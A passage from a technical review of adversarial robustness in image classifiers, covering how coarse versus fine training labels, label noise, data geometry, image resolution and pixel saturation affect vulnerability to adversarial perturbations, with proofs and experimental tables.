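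Sanyal and colleagues' explanation was that standard training favours boundaries simpler than robustness requires. They illustrated this with small discs of data in the plane. One class has discs centred at (0,0), (1,1), (2,2) and so on, and the other has discs centred at (0,1), (1,2), (2,3) and so on. A straight line can separate the classes, but even the best one passes within about 0.35 of the centres. A zigzag boundary that assigns each point to the class of its nearest centre stays 0.5 away from all of them. They also trained a network with a separate label for each disc, then merged its outputs into the two classes. Its boundary was more complex than that of a network trained on two labels, and its margins were wider. Adversarial training on the two labels gave the widest margins.

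### Why coarse labels lead to averaged features

*Feature Averaging* gives a proof for a simplified kind of data. The inputs form $k$ clusters in a space of $d$ dimensions, and each input is the centre $\mu_j$ of a random cluster plus random noise:

$$x = \mu_j + \xi, \qquad \xi \sim N(0, I_d)$$

The cluster centres all have length $\sqrt{d}$ and are at right angles to one another. Roughly half the clusters, the set $J_+$, have the label +1, and the rest, $J_-$, have the label −1. For example, the clusters could be kinds of animal and vehicle, and the two labels *animal* and *vehicle*.

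The network has one layer of $2m$ trainable neurons. Each neuron multiplies the input by a list of weights, adds a constant and replaces a negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU. Half of the neurons count towards the positive label and half towards the negative:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m} \mathrm{ReLU}(w_{+,r} \cdot x + b_{+,r}) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m} \mathrm{ReLU}(w_{-,r} \cdot x + b_{-,r})$$

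The network answers +1 if $f(x)$ is above zero. Training starts from tiny random weights and reduces the loss by gradient descent with small steps. The theorem is that the network soon classifies almost all clean inputs correctly, and that the weights of every positive neuron then approach the same multiple of the sum of all the positive centres. The negative neurons do the same with the negative centres.

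This happens because a positive neuron lowers the loss by responding to any positive input. At each training step, its weights gain a small multiple of every positive input that activates it. The noise in these inputs largely cancels in the sum, leaving the cluster centres. If one cluster lags, its examples have a higher loss and therefore a larger gradient, so it catches up. With only two labels, the network gains nothing by using separate neurons for separate clusters.

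The attack follows from the form of the weights. Up to a constant factor, the trained network is

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j \in J_+} \mu_j \cdot x\Big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j \in J_-} \mu_j \cdot x\Big)$$

Take an input at a positive centre, $x = \mu_i$, and ignore the noise. Because the centres are at right angles, the first sum is $\mu_i \cdot \mu_i = d$ and the second is 0, so $f(x) = d$. Now subtract a little of every positive centre and add a little of every negative one, which means moving against the direction

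$$v = \sum_{j \in J_+} \mu_j - \sum_{j \in J_-} \mu_j$$

This is a combination of $k$ perpendicular vectors of length $\sqrt{d}$, so its length is $\sqrt{kd}$. That length is also the rate at which the output falls along this path. After a distance $t$ the output is $d - t\sqrt{kd}$, and it reaches zero at

$$t = \frac{d}{\sqrt{kd}} = \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}$$

The input contains only one centre, but the attacker can use all $k$ of them, because the same neurons respond to all of them.

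A more robust network exists for the same data. It has one neuron per cluster, with a threshold:

$$g(x) = \sum_{j \in J_+} \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\mu_j \cdot x - \frac{d}{2}\Big) - \sum_{j \in J_-} \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\mu_j \cdot x - \frac{d}{2}\Big)$$

At $x = \mu_i$ only neuron $i$ is above its threshold, and small changes along the other centres have no effect. To bring the output to zero, the attacker has to remove half of $\mu_i$, a distance of $\sqrt{d}/2$. The table gives the distances for ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR image.

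| Distance | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the averaged network | $\sqrt{d/k}$ | 17.5 |
| Proven robust radius of the one-neuron-per-cluster network | $\sqrt{d}/3$ | 18.5 |
| Attack that brings that network's output to zero, ignoring noise | $\sqrt{d}/2$ | 27.7 |
| Half the distance between two centres | $\sqrt{d/2}$ | 39.2 |
| Typical length of the random noise | $\sqrt{d}$ | 55.4 |

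No classifier can withstand every attack of half the distance between two centres, because an attacker who can move inputs that far can bring two with different labels to the same point. The averaged network fails at less than half that distance. It withstands random noise three times as long as the attack, because random noise hardly moves the input in the direction $v$.

The gap grows with the number of clusters that share a label. With 1,000 clusters in the same space, the attack would need a distance of only 1.8, while the limit would still be 39.2. According to this theory, a label such as *animal* is fragile because it covers many different things.

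### What cluster labels change

The developer could instead label every training input with its cluster, train a $k$-way classifier, and then compare the total probability of the positive clusters with that of the negative ones. *Feature Averaging* proves that gradient descent then aligns each neuron with a single cluster centre. The resulting two-way classifier resists every change to an input up to a distance proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. The proof requires longer training than the two-label case, by a factor of order $k^8$.

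Fine labels alone do not guarantee this result, as a counterexample in the same paper shows. Give cluster $j$ the score

$$f_j(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\big(\mu_j + \sum_{l \in J_s} \mu_l\big) \cdot x\Big)$$

where $J_s$ is the set of clusters that share its coarse label. At the centre of cluster $i$, the score for $i$ is $2d$, the other clusters with the same coarse label score $d$, and the rest score 0. The network therefore names every cluster correctly and has almost no training loss. But each score still contains the averaged features, so the same attack works, at a distance of about $2\sqrt{d/k}$ when $k$ is large. The fine labels permit both this network and the robust one, and it is gradient descent from small weights that leads to the robust one.

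The proof covers perturbations only up to $\sqrt{d}/10$. In 3,072 dimensions this is 5.5, well below the radius of $\sqrt{d/k}$, or 17.5 for ten clusters, at which the averaged network fails. The proven radius exceeds $\sqrt{d/k}$ only with more than 100 clusters, and the theorem assumes that $d$ is at least of order $k^{10}$. For ten clusters, the evidence that cluster labels help is therefore experimental. In simulations with $k = 10$, $d = 3{,}072$ and 1,000 training inputs, two-label training produced averaged weights, and training on cluster labels gave a more robust two-way classifier. Fifty times as much data did not remove the averaging, and using centres of unequal length or not quite at right angles made little difference.

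The averaging required small initial weights and a small learning rate. The choice of optimiser probably matters too. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) studies similar clusters and proves that plain gradient descent learns a linear classifier with a needlessly small margin, while Adam, a widely used variant that adapts the step size for each weight, learns a nonlinear one closer to the best possible. The paper's experiments test misleading features and shifts in the data, not adversarial attacks, but they suggest that a network trained with Adam may benefit less from fine labels.

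*Feature Averaging* also tested the prediction on real images, with ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch. The coarse labels for MNIST were odd and even digits. For CIFAR-10, they were the first five classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat and deer) and the last five (dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). One network learned the two coarse labels and the other learned all ten original labels. The ten-label network's coarse answer was the sum of its scores for one group of five classes minus the sum for the other five. The ten-label network had higher accuracy under PGD than the two-label network on both datasets, for both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

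A further experiment tested for averaging inside a network. The last layer of a ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10 was replaced with a small two-layer network, and only that part was trained, on either two labels or ten. With two labels, the weights for each label were about equally aligned with the typical features of all five classes it covered. With ten, each set of weights was aligned mainly with one class. The earlier layers were not retrained, so the experiment shows averaging in the final layers but not how much of it happens in the earlier ones.

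Both this work and Fine2Coarse used PGD and ordinary training in their tests on real images. Adding up scores may make the gradient harder for PGD to follow, so part of the gain could come from failed attacks.

### Irrelevant distinctions between fine labels

Training on fine labels does not always improve even clean accuracy. Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2026), in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, explain this by splitting the training loss in two. If $\hat{y}$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct fine label, and $\hat{Y}$ is the total probability it gives to the correct coarse class, then

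$$-\log \hat{y} = -\log \hat{Y} + \log \frac{\hat{Y}}{\hat{y}}$$

The first term on the right is the loss for the coarse question, and the second penalises confusion within the coarse class. Suppose the network gives a photograph of a cat a probability of 0.5 for cat, 0.4 for dog and 0.1 for vehicles. The coarse loss is 0.11 and the second term is 0.59, so most of the training signal is about telling cats from dogs, which is irrelevant to whether the image shows an animal.

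Whether that signal helps depends on how much the boundaries between fine classes overlap with the boundary between coarse classes. Pirovano and colleagues trained small networks on four CIFAR-10 classes grouped in different ways. Fine labels never gave higher accuracy for separating animals from vehicles, because the network also had to learn an unnecessary boundary between cats and dogs. They consistently helped when the network had to separate cats and trucks from dogs and cars, since most of the boundaries between fine classes also separated the coarse classes.

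Which labels work better also depends on the amount of training data. On four image datasets with two coarse classes of four fine classes each, fine labels helped small networks when training images were scarce, but coarse labels were better when images were plentiful. The extra term seems to be a useful constraint when many different solutions fit the data and a hindrance when few do. AlexNet, a much larger network, did not always follow this pattern, so it may not extend to current models.

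These results concern clean accuracy, but they bear on the robustness tests. *Feature Averaging* groups cats with airplanes and dogs with trucks in CIFAR-10, and fine labels help most with this kind of artificial grouping. Separating animals from vehicles would be a harder test of the theory. Fine2Coarse is some evidence that fine labels also help with natural groupings, because the coarse classes of CIFAR-100 are natural ones such as trees.

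Fine labels also help with a different kind of robustness, to natural changes in the data such as photographs from a new source. *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023) trained networks on merged labels, then trained them further on another task. Coarser labels in the first round generally made the final network less robust, and using all 1,000 ImageNet labels worked best. However, a first round with only five labels was still much better than no first round.

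### Attacks that cross a coarse boundary

A merged answer is wrong only if the attack moves the image into another coarse class. Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021) call such an image a hierarchical adversarial example in *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. They make the distinction because a self-driving car that mistakes a pedestrian for a vehicle is more dangerous than one that mistakes a car for a bus.

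Ordinary untargeted attacks tend to cause errors within a coarse class, as they did for the cats in Tian and colleagues' test. When PGD made a TRADES-trained CIFAR-10 network mislabel an image, the wrong label was in the correct coarse class (animal or vehicle) 77% of the time, the same share as for the network's mistakes on unaltered images. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) found the same pattern in a robust ResNet-18, where the success rate of attacks between vehicles and animals could drop to almost zero.

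Such figures make coarse answers look safer than they are, because an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, including one in the same coarse class. Ma and colleagues therefore built an attack that only counts coarse errors. It runs targeted PGD towards each fine label outside the true coarse class in turn, until one attempt succeeds or every such label has been tried. The table shows the results for one ResNet-50 trained on the fine labels of CIFAR-100, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and 200 steps. The last column comes from a random sample of 1,000 test images.

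| Training | Fine accuracy, untargeted attack | Coarse accuracy, same attack | Coarse accuracy, attack on the coarse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 24.9% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 20.9% | 37.0% | 24.0% |
| TRADES | 26.5% | 41.3% | 28.8% |

Merging 100 labels into 20 seems to raise the adversarially trained network's accuracy from 20.9% to 37.0%, but only 3 points of that gain remain when the attacker tries to change the coarse answer. The true difference is probably a little larger, since Ma and colleagues did not use the stronger attack to look for fine errors. Fine labels may improve an undefended network, but they do not replace a defence. The network in the first row had ordinary training with all 100 fine labels, and the attack changed its coarse answer on every image in the sample.

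Several designs build the two levels of label into the network. Ma and colleagues trained one network to choose the coarse class and 20 others to choose among the fine labels within each class. The probability of a fine label is then a product:

$$P(\text{fine} \mid x) = P(\text{coarse} \mid x) \times P(\text{fine} \mid x, \text{coarse})$$

They trained every part adversarially and reported a significant improvement, but on CIFAR-100 it was tiny. Against the strongest attack in the table, coarse accuracy rose from 24.0% to 24.4% with adversarial training and from 28.8% to 28.9% with TRADES. On 1,000 images, those gains amount to four images and one image, well within sampling error. Clean accuracy on the fine labels fell by about 10 points.

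Achddou, Di Martino and Sapiro (2020), in *Nested Learning for Multi-Granular Tasks*, use the same product within one network, which predicts the coarse label first and then refines it with further information from the image. They report better resistance to distortions and adversarial attacks. *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* (2021) grades errors by how far apart the true and predicted labels are in the class hierarchy, instead of dividing them into coarse and fine. It proposes attacks that aim for severe mistakes, and adversarial training that introduces the levels of the hierarchy gradually.

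A model that is robust on fine labels is not always robust on coarse ones. In *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026), models that match images to text labels underwent adversarial training on fine classes such as *kit fox*, but were still easy to attack when the labels were broader categories. This is probably because such a model compares the image with the text of the coarse label, and training on fine labels did not protect that comparison. Adding adversarial examples made for the coarse labels improved robustness.

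### Why some experiments favour fewer labels

Extra labels change both what counts as an error and what the network learns. The first effect always favours fewer labels, because merging labels on a fixed network can only remove errors. The limit that Fawzi and colleagues proved also reflects this effect, since it depends on the labels in the final answer and not on those used in training. When two networks are judged on the same coarse labels, only the second effect can differ, and extra training labels have sometimes made networks more robust and sometimes less.

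| Experiment | Training | Coarse question | More robust after training on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanyal and colleagues | Ordinary | 20 groups of five classes | Fine labels |
| *Feature Averaging* | Ordinary | Two groups of five classes | Fine labels |
| Qian and colleagues | Adversarial | One class against nine | Coarse labels |

The training method may explain the disagreement. Ordinary training on coarse labels does not push a network to separate the clusters, so fine labels add that pressure. Adversarial training already penalises averaged features, because the attack exploits them. In the simulations in *Feature Averaging*, adversarial training on two labels partly separated the clusters and made the network nearly as robust as training on cluster labels did. If adversarial training provides most of the benefit anyway, extra labels mainly use up network capacity.

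The type of question could also be responsible, since Qian and colleagues set one class against all the rest, whereas the other two experiments used groups of equal size. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the divided network chose the coarse class with a part trained only on coarse labels, while the single network learned only fine labels. Both were trained adversarially, and their coarse accuracy under the strongest attack was almost the same. This fits the idea that fine labels matter less under adversarial training, but the comparison is not clean because the divided network consisted of ResNet-10s, which are much smaller than the single network.

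For a developer who needs only coarse answers and does not plan to use adversarial training, fine labels are probably worth using if they already exist. The evidence does not suggest that they help with adversarial training. If the application needs fine answers, any confusion between fine classes is an error, and the extra labels make the attacker's task easier.

### Wrong labels

All of this assumes that the training labels are correct, but even MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain mistakes. A large network can fit the wrong labels perfectly and still be accurate on new images, which researchers call benign overfitting. Sanyal and colleagues showed that fitting wrong labels can nevertheless make a network vulnerable to adversarial attack.

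Their theorem covers data that lie in a set of $n$ small balls, each of radius $\rho$ and each containing inputs of only one class. In the simplest case, the balls are equally likely and contain all the data. If a share $\eta$ of the training labels is wrong, a random training example is a wrongly labelled member of a given ball with probability $\eta/n$. The chance that $m$ examples include no such member is $(1 - \eta/n)^m$. Adding up this chance over all $n$ balls shows that every ball contains at least one wrong label, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, once

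$$m \ge \frac{n}{\eta} \log \frac{n}{\delta}$$

With enough training examples, every input lies within $2\rho$ of one with the wrong label. A network that fits all of its training labels misclassifies that example, so an attacker only has to move the input there. With 100 balls, 1% wrong labels and $\delta = 0.05$, about 76,000 training examples are enough to make every input vulnerable.

Sanyal and colleagues showed the effect with two MNIST images, one of a 0 and one of a 1. They made 4,000 training examples by adding random noise to these images, then flipped some of the labels. At one noise level, the test error stayed close to zero over a range of flip rates while the error under attack rose sharply. In the network's internal features, most adversarial examples lay close to wrongly labelled training examples of the opposite class. The network learned the wrongly labelled examples late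 in training, so stopping early left it less vulnerable.

Adversarial training only partly prevents a network from learning wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training set, or 9,000 images. A normally trained network fitted all of them. An adversarially trained one failed to fit 997 training examples, 994 of which had random labels. But about 8,100 of the 9,000 random labels would have been wrong, so the network must still have learned most of the wrong labels.

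The network also fails to learn some unusual but correctly labelled images, which is partly why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. A strange-looking dog and a cat labelled *dog* are both unlike most training images with that label, so the network can fail to learn either one. If the test set contains similar dogs, the network misclassifies them too.

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed the assumption about balls with a single class. Their theorem applies to any data in a bounded region and to any classifier that fits the noisy labels. With enough training examples, at least a quarter of inputs are vulnerable. The number of examples required depends on how many balls of radius $\rho/2$ it takes to cover the region. For MNIST with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.2, their rough estimate is at least $10^{784}$ images, although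 the effect appears in practice with 50,000.

A better proof of the same kind cannot close the gap, because Paleka and Sanyal constructed a case in which a classifier fits exponentially many noisy labels and stays robust. It does so by confining each wrong answer to a tiny region around its example. Real networks must therefore be more vulnerable than the theorem requires. Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that neural networks extend each wrong answer over a much larger region, especially in directions where there are no data, so that many correctly labelled inputs lie close to it. They illustrate this with a two-dimensional example.

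Which images have the wrong labels also matters. Random errors are nearly as harmful as errors placed by an attacker when the random case has twice the perturbation budget and somewhat more training data. Paleka and Sanyal tested human errors by training ResNet-34 networks on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that people had relabelled by majority vote, with about 9% and 40% of the labels wrong, respectively. On both datasets, random errors at the same rate left the network more vulnerable than human errors did. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on human labels was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels.

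People tend to mislabel unusual images, which have few others near them, so an attacker can exploit each mistake against only a few inputs. Judging by the two error rates, people also make many more mistakes with 100 labels than with ten, which is a practical drawback of fine labels. Some of those mistakes are harmless if the final answer is coarse, since confusing a maple with an oak has no effect once both become *tree*.

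## How the shape of the input data limits robustness

A robust classifier may not exist, even with perfect labels and unlimited training data. If the inputs of each class spread out widely enough through the space of possible images, almost all of them lie close to a region that the classifier labels differently, wherever it puts its boundaries. Several well-known proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable rely on this fact. Real images do not seem to spread out as these proofs require, but networks trained on them are still vulnerable.

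### Concentration of measure

In a space with many dimensions, most of a region's volume lies close to its edge. For example, shrinking the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions by 1% multiplies its volume by $0.99^{3072}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-14}$, so practically all of the ball's volume lies in the outermost 1% of its radius. Mathematicians call the general version of this effect concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, if a set fills at least half of the space, nearly every point is a short distance from that set.

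Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, applied this to images. Their result works directly with pixel values, whereas the limit that Fawzi and colleagues proved needs a smooth generator. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an image of $n$ values is a point in the unit cube $[0,1]^n$. Suppose a classifier gives label $c$ to at most half of the cube, as it must for every label except possibly one. The other labels together then fill at least half. For the cube and the $\ell_2$ norm, an inequality similar to the Gaussian isoperimetric one shows that the points more than $\varepsilon$ away from every other label have a total volume of at most

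$$\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

Only inputs in this small volume can be safe. How many inputs of class $c$ can fit there depends on how densely they are packed. Let $U_c$ be the highest density that the class reaches anywhere, on a scale where inputs that fill the whole cube evenly have density 1. Then the probability that a random input of class $c$ is either already misclassified or has an adversarial example within $\varepsilon$ is at least

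$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

(The published theorem has $2\pi$ in the exponent, a slip that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected from the proof.)

Suppose ten classes each fill a tenth of the cube evenly, so that $U_c = 10$. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the formula gives 93%. In a CIFAR-sized image, a change of length 1 spread equally over all pixel values alters each by fewer than five brightness steps, while two random points in the cube are typically about 23 apart. The formula does not contain $n$, but distances in the cube grow with $\sqrt{n}$, so the same $\varepsilon$ becomes a smaller change relative to the image as the number of pixels rises.

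*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) applies a sharper form of the inequality to the same ten classes. It implies that at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, at least 94% of inputs would be vulnerable even if the classifier made no errors on unaltered inputs. But the best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's list has 87.3% robust accuracy at that budget, so CIFAR-10 photographs cannot be spread through the cube even roughly as the inequality assumes.

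Concentration also helps explain why random noise is a poor test for adversarial examples. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) studies two classes that each fill a ball of radius 1, with a flat boundary halfway between the centres. If the centres are 0.1 apart in 196,608 dimensions, the size of a 256 by 256 colour image, the balls overlap heavily, but nearly all the points in each one lie about 0.05 from the boundary and on the correct side. The classifier is therefore almost never wrong on unaltered inputs, but an attack of length 0.1 succeeds on almost all of them. A random change of length up to 2.5 causes an error with a probability of at most two in a billion, because it almost always moves the input only a tiny distance towards the boundary.

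Sutton and colleagues saw the same pattern in networks trained to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Random changes ten times as large as a successful attack usually did not fool them. Adding noise to the training images lowered their accuracy a lot and did little to reduce the vulnerability.

### When a robust classifier can exist

The inevitability proof guarantees nothing if the inputs of a class are concentrated in a tiny part of the cube, because $U_c$ is then enormous and the lower bound on the share of vulnerable inputs falls below zero. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises a similar objection to this family of proofs. These proofs rely on most points in a high-dimensional region being close to its boundary, so they don't explain adversarial examples if natural images lie in the middle.

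*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) made the objection precise. It calls a class "concentrated" if the class is packed into a tiny volume, which is confusing because concentration of measure leads to the opposite conclusion about robustness. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use a clearer term for such a class, "localised".

Scale the images so that they fit inside a ball of radius 1, and let $q_k$ be the distribution of inputs in class $k$. The class is localised if some set $S_k$ satisfies

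$$q_k(S_k) \ge 1-\delta \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Vol}(S_k) \le C e^{-n\varepsilon}$$

Localisation is necessary for robustness. If any classifier has an error rate of at most $\delta$ under attacks of size $\varepsilon$, at least one class must be localised, with $C$ equal to the volume of that label's decision region. If the classes are equally common, every class must be localised, although the share of inputs outside $S_k$ may be as large as $\delta$ times the number of classes. The proof again uses the shrinking ball. An input is safe only if it lies at least $\varepsilon$ inside its label's decision region. Removing an outer layer of thickness $\varepsilon$ from a ball of radius 1 leaves at most $e^{-n\varepsilon}$ of its volume, and the Brunn–Minkowski theorem implies that no other region in the ball keeps a larger fraction of its own volume.

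The condition requires little of the data when almost all of it has the same label. Pal and colleagues give the example of a dataset with 95% dogs and 5% cats. A classifier that always answers "dog" is wrong 5% of the time, with or without an attack, no matter how the dog examples are distributed.

Localisation guarantees that a robust classifier exists if the classes are also separated. Without separation, all the classes could crowd into the same tiny set, where even an accurate classifier might be impossible. If at most a share $\gamma$ of each class lies within $2\varepsilon$ of the set where any other class is localised, some classifier has an error rate of at most $\delta + \gamma$ under attack. This classifier gives label $k$ to every point within $\varepsilon$ of $S_k$. These enlarged sets don't overlap if the original sets are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, and any overlap adds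 at most $\gamma$ to the error rate.

A class can have almost no volume and still stretch across the whole input space. Pal and colleagues describe a cube with coordinates from −1 to 1, crossed by two thin sheets. One class fills the sheet where the first coordinate is nearly zero, and the other fills the sheet where the second is nearly zero. Only inputs near where the sheets cross are at risk. If the sheets are very thin, the error under attack is at most about $2\varepsilon$, or 10% at a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

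Their direct counterexample to the claim that adversarial examples are inevitable uses a sphere, where Shafahi and colleagues had proved a similar theorem. The first class lies within 0.1 of a fixed point $P$, and its density rises without limit towards $P$ so that every distance up to 0.1 is equally likely. The second class covers the rest of the sphere evenly. A flat cut at distance 0.1 from $P$ separates the two classes. An attacker who can move a point by up to 0.01 can push a tenth of the first class across the cut, but almost none of the second in high dimensions, because nearly all of the sphere is far from $P$. If the two classes are equally common, the error under attack is about 5%.

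Shafahi and colleagues had already acknowledged that images might lie on low-dimensional surfaces, where the density is infinite. They suggested adding a little random noise to every image before applying the theorem, to give the data some volume. The noise makes the density finite, but it can still be far too high for the theorem to guarantee anything.

Both results can be true because they concern different distributions. Pal and colleagues also prove that a robust classifier exists but give no general way to find it, and other researchers have shown that finding one can be computationally hard.

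### Higher resolution

Shafahi and colleagues proved that enlarging MNIST images by replacing each pixel with a $b \times b$ block of identical pixels has no real effect on the best possible robustness, although concentration of measure might suggest that images with more pixels are easier to attack. An attack of $\ell_2$ size $\varepsilon$ on the original image corresponds to one of size $b\varepsilon$ on the enlargement, with the same change per pixel. Networks with ordinary training became more fragile as the images grew. Adversarially trained networks followed the theorem closely, and the distance needed to attack them doubled each time the image width doubled.

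Shafahi and colleagues also compared MNIST images enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs. The two datasets have almost the same number of dimensions (3,136 and 3,072) and both have ten labels, yet networks trained on CIFAR-10 were far more vulnerable. They attributed this to the greater variety of images within each CIFAR-10 class, which lowers $U_c$.

However, enlarged digits contain no new detail, unlike high-resolution photographs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore started from large images and shrank them to four sizes: 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels on each side. They used three datasets. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, and Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB has 17,411 artificial images, each labelled with the program that generated it. For each dataset and size, they trained four network designs under each of four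 conditions: no defence, adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input, and removal of noise from the input. This produced 192 networks, each trained on a single image size.

They first measured how localised the classes are. For each class they found the smallest box that contains all its images, with sides along the directions in which the images vary independently (the principal components), and computed

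$$\lambda = -\frac{\ln(\text{volume of the box})}{n}$$

The geometric mean of the box's side lengths is $e^{-\lambda}$. This calculation needs more images than dimensions, so it used smaller pictures than the attacks did and at least 30,000 altered copies per class, made by cropping, rotating, filtering and similar steps.

| Average $\lambda$ per class | 32×32 | 48×48 | 64×64 | 96×96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
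| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

For VegSeed, the average side of the box falls from 0.45 to 0.05. The volume would shrink exponentially with the number of dimensions even if $\lambda$ stayed constant, and because $\lambda$ falls, it shrinks faster. One likely reason for the fall is that neighbouring pixels in a large photograph are nearly the same, so the extra dimensions add little variation. The exact values are less certain than the trend because VegSeed has only 300 original images per class. Altered copies of those images may miss much of the variety in a real class, which would make the box too small.

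For classes this localised, the inevitability theorem can guarantee adversarial examples only if the attacker makes very large changes. The density $U_c$ is at least $e^{n\lambda}$, so $\pi$ times the attacker's mean squared change per pixel value must be at least roughly $\lambda$. For VegSeed at 32×32, that requires a typical change of half the full brightness range, enough to turn any picture grey. At 96×96, it requires almost the whole range. The attacks that worked made far smaller changes.

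Attacks also became easier as resolution rose. The table shows the size of change that was enough to fool the most robust network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The per-pixel figures are root-mean-square changes in brightness steps, and the $\ell_2$ distances are calculated from the same measurements.

| Dataset | Per pixel value, 64×64 | Per pixel value, 400×400 | Total $\ell_2$, 64×64 | Total $\ell_2$, 400×400 |
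|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report that as images got larger, the mean squared error of the adversarial changes fell by a factor of about 6 for Food-30 and more than 20 for ResynthDB. The trend held across network designs and defences, and for targeted attacks. Larger images were easier to attack only in the sense that they needed a smaller change per pixel. The total $\ell_2$ distance rose on all three datasets, so under a fixed $\ell_2$ budget the larger images would have been harder to attack. The per-pixel measure better reflects what a person would notice. By that measure, simply enlarging an image doesn't affect the best possible robustness, so the decline must come from the added detail, the networks or both.

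These findings remove the main theoretical reason to think adversarial examples on photographs are unavoidable, but they don't make any existing model safe. Localisation is necessary for a robust classifier to exist, but not sufficient, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider it generally intractable to check whether real image distributions are separated. The distances Dai and colleagues measured between CIFAR-10 images suggest that the classes are well separated, although a finite sample can't rule out closer pairs. Even if a robust classifier exists, training may not find it. It is also still unknown whether the effect of resolution comes from geometry, the data or the design of the networks.

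### The same pictures with different pixel values

Ding and colleagues showed that robustness can change greatly even when the pictures, their labels and the number of pixels stay essentially the same. Their theoretical argument starts from the Bayes classifier, which gives each input its most probable label and therefore has the lowest possible error on unaltered inputs. Suppose a reversible rule transforms every image. A classifier for the new images can reverse the rule and then apply the original Bayes classifier, so the lowest possible error stays the same. But the rule may change the distances between images, and therefore how many inputs lie close to the decision boundary.

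Two versions of a classification task both use images of 3,072 values drawn uniformly from the unit cube, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. In the first version, the label depends only on whether the first pixel value is above one half. The attacker can change the Bayes classifier's answer only if that value is within 8/255 of one half, which is true of 6.3% of images. In the second version, the label depends on whether the sum of all the values is above its average. The sum has a standard deviation of 16, but the attacker can move it by 96 by shifting every value by 8/255, so nearly every image is vulnerable. The versions differ this much even though each label covers half the cube in both, a reversible mapping of the images can turn the first into the second, and the Bayes classifier makes no errors on unaltered images in either.

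The one-pixel version also shows why the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues is weak for $\ell_\infty$ attacks on the cube. A boundary like this one exposes so few inputs to attack that no proof can guarantee many adversarial examples for every classifier. In the second version, the Bayes classifier isn't the most robust one, because a classifier that always gives the same answer would be right half the time under any attack.

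For the experiments, Ding and colleagues made MNIST more like CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10 more like MNIST. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, while photographs have many intermediate values. They "smoothed" the digits by adding grey edges, and also made a version with every pixel rounded to 0 or 1. They "saturated" the photographs by pushing each value $x$ away from mid-grey:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,\frac{|2x-1|^{2/p}}{2}$$

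Level $p = 2$ leaves the image unchanged, lower levels pull pixel values towards grey, and an infinite level rounds them to 0 or 1. For each version, one network was trained normally and one adversarially, and both were tested on images from that version. The $\ell_\infty$ budgets were 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Version | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
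|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rounded | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, smoothed (width 5) | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.6% |
| MNIST, smoothed (width 8) | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, level 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, level 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, level 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, rounded | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

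Between level 1 and level 16, clean accuracy with ordinary training varies by about two points, while robust accuracy more than doubles. At the extreme, where every pixel is 0 or 1, a change of 0.3 can't move a value past one half, so a network that rounds its input removes the attack completely. The best possible robust accuracy then equals the best clean accuracy. But rounding also removes some information from CIFAR-10 images, which is why clean accuracy drops to 80%.

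Saturation is not a defence for ordinary photographs. In these tests, the attacker could alter the image only after saturation. Saturation helps an attacker who can alter the original photograph, because it can enlarge the alteration. At level 4, a change of 8 brightness steps to a mid-grey pixel becomes a change of 32.

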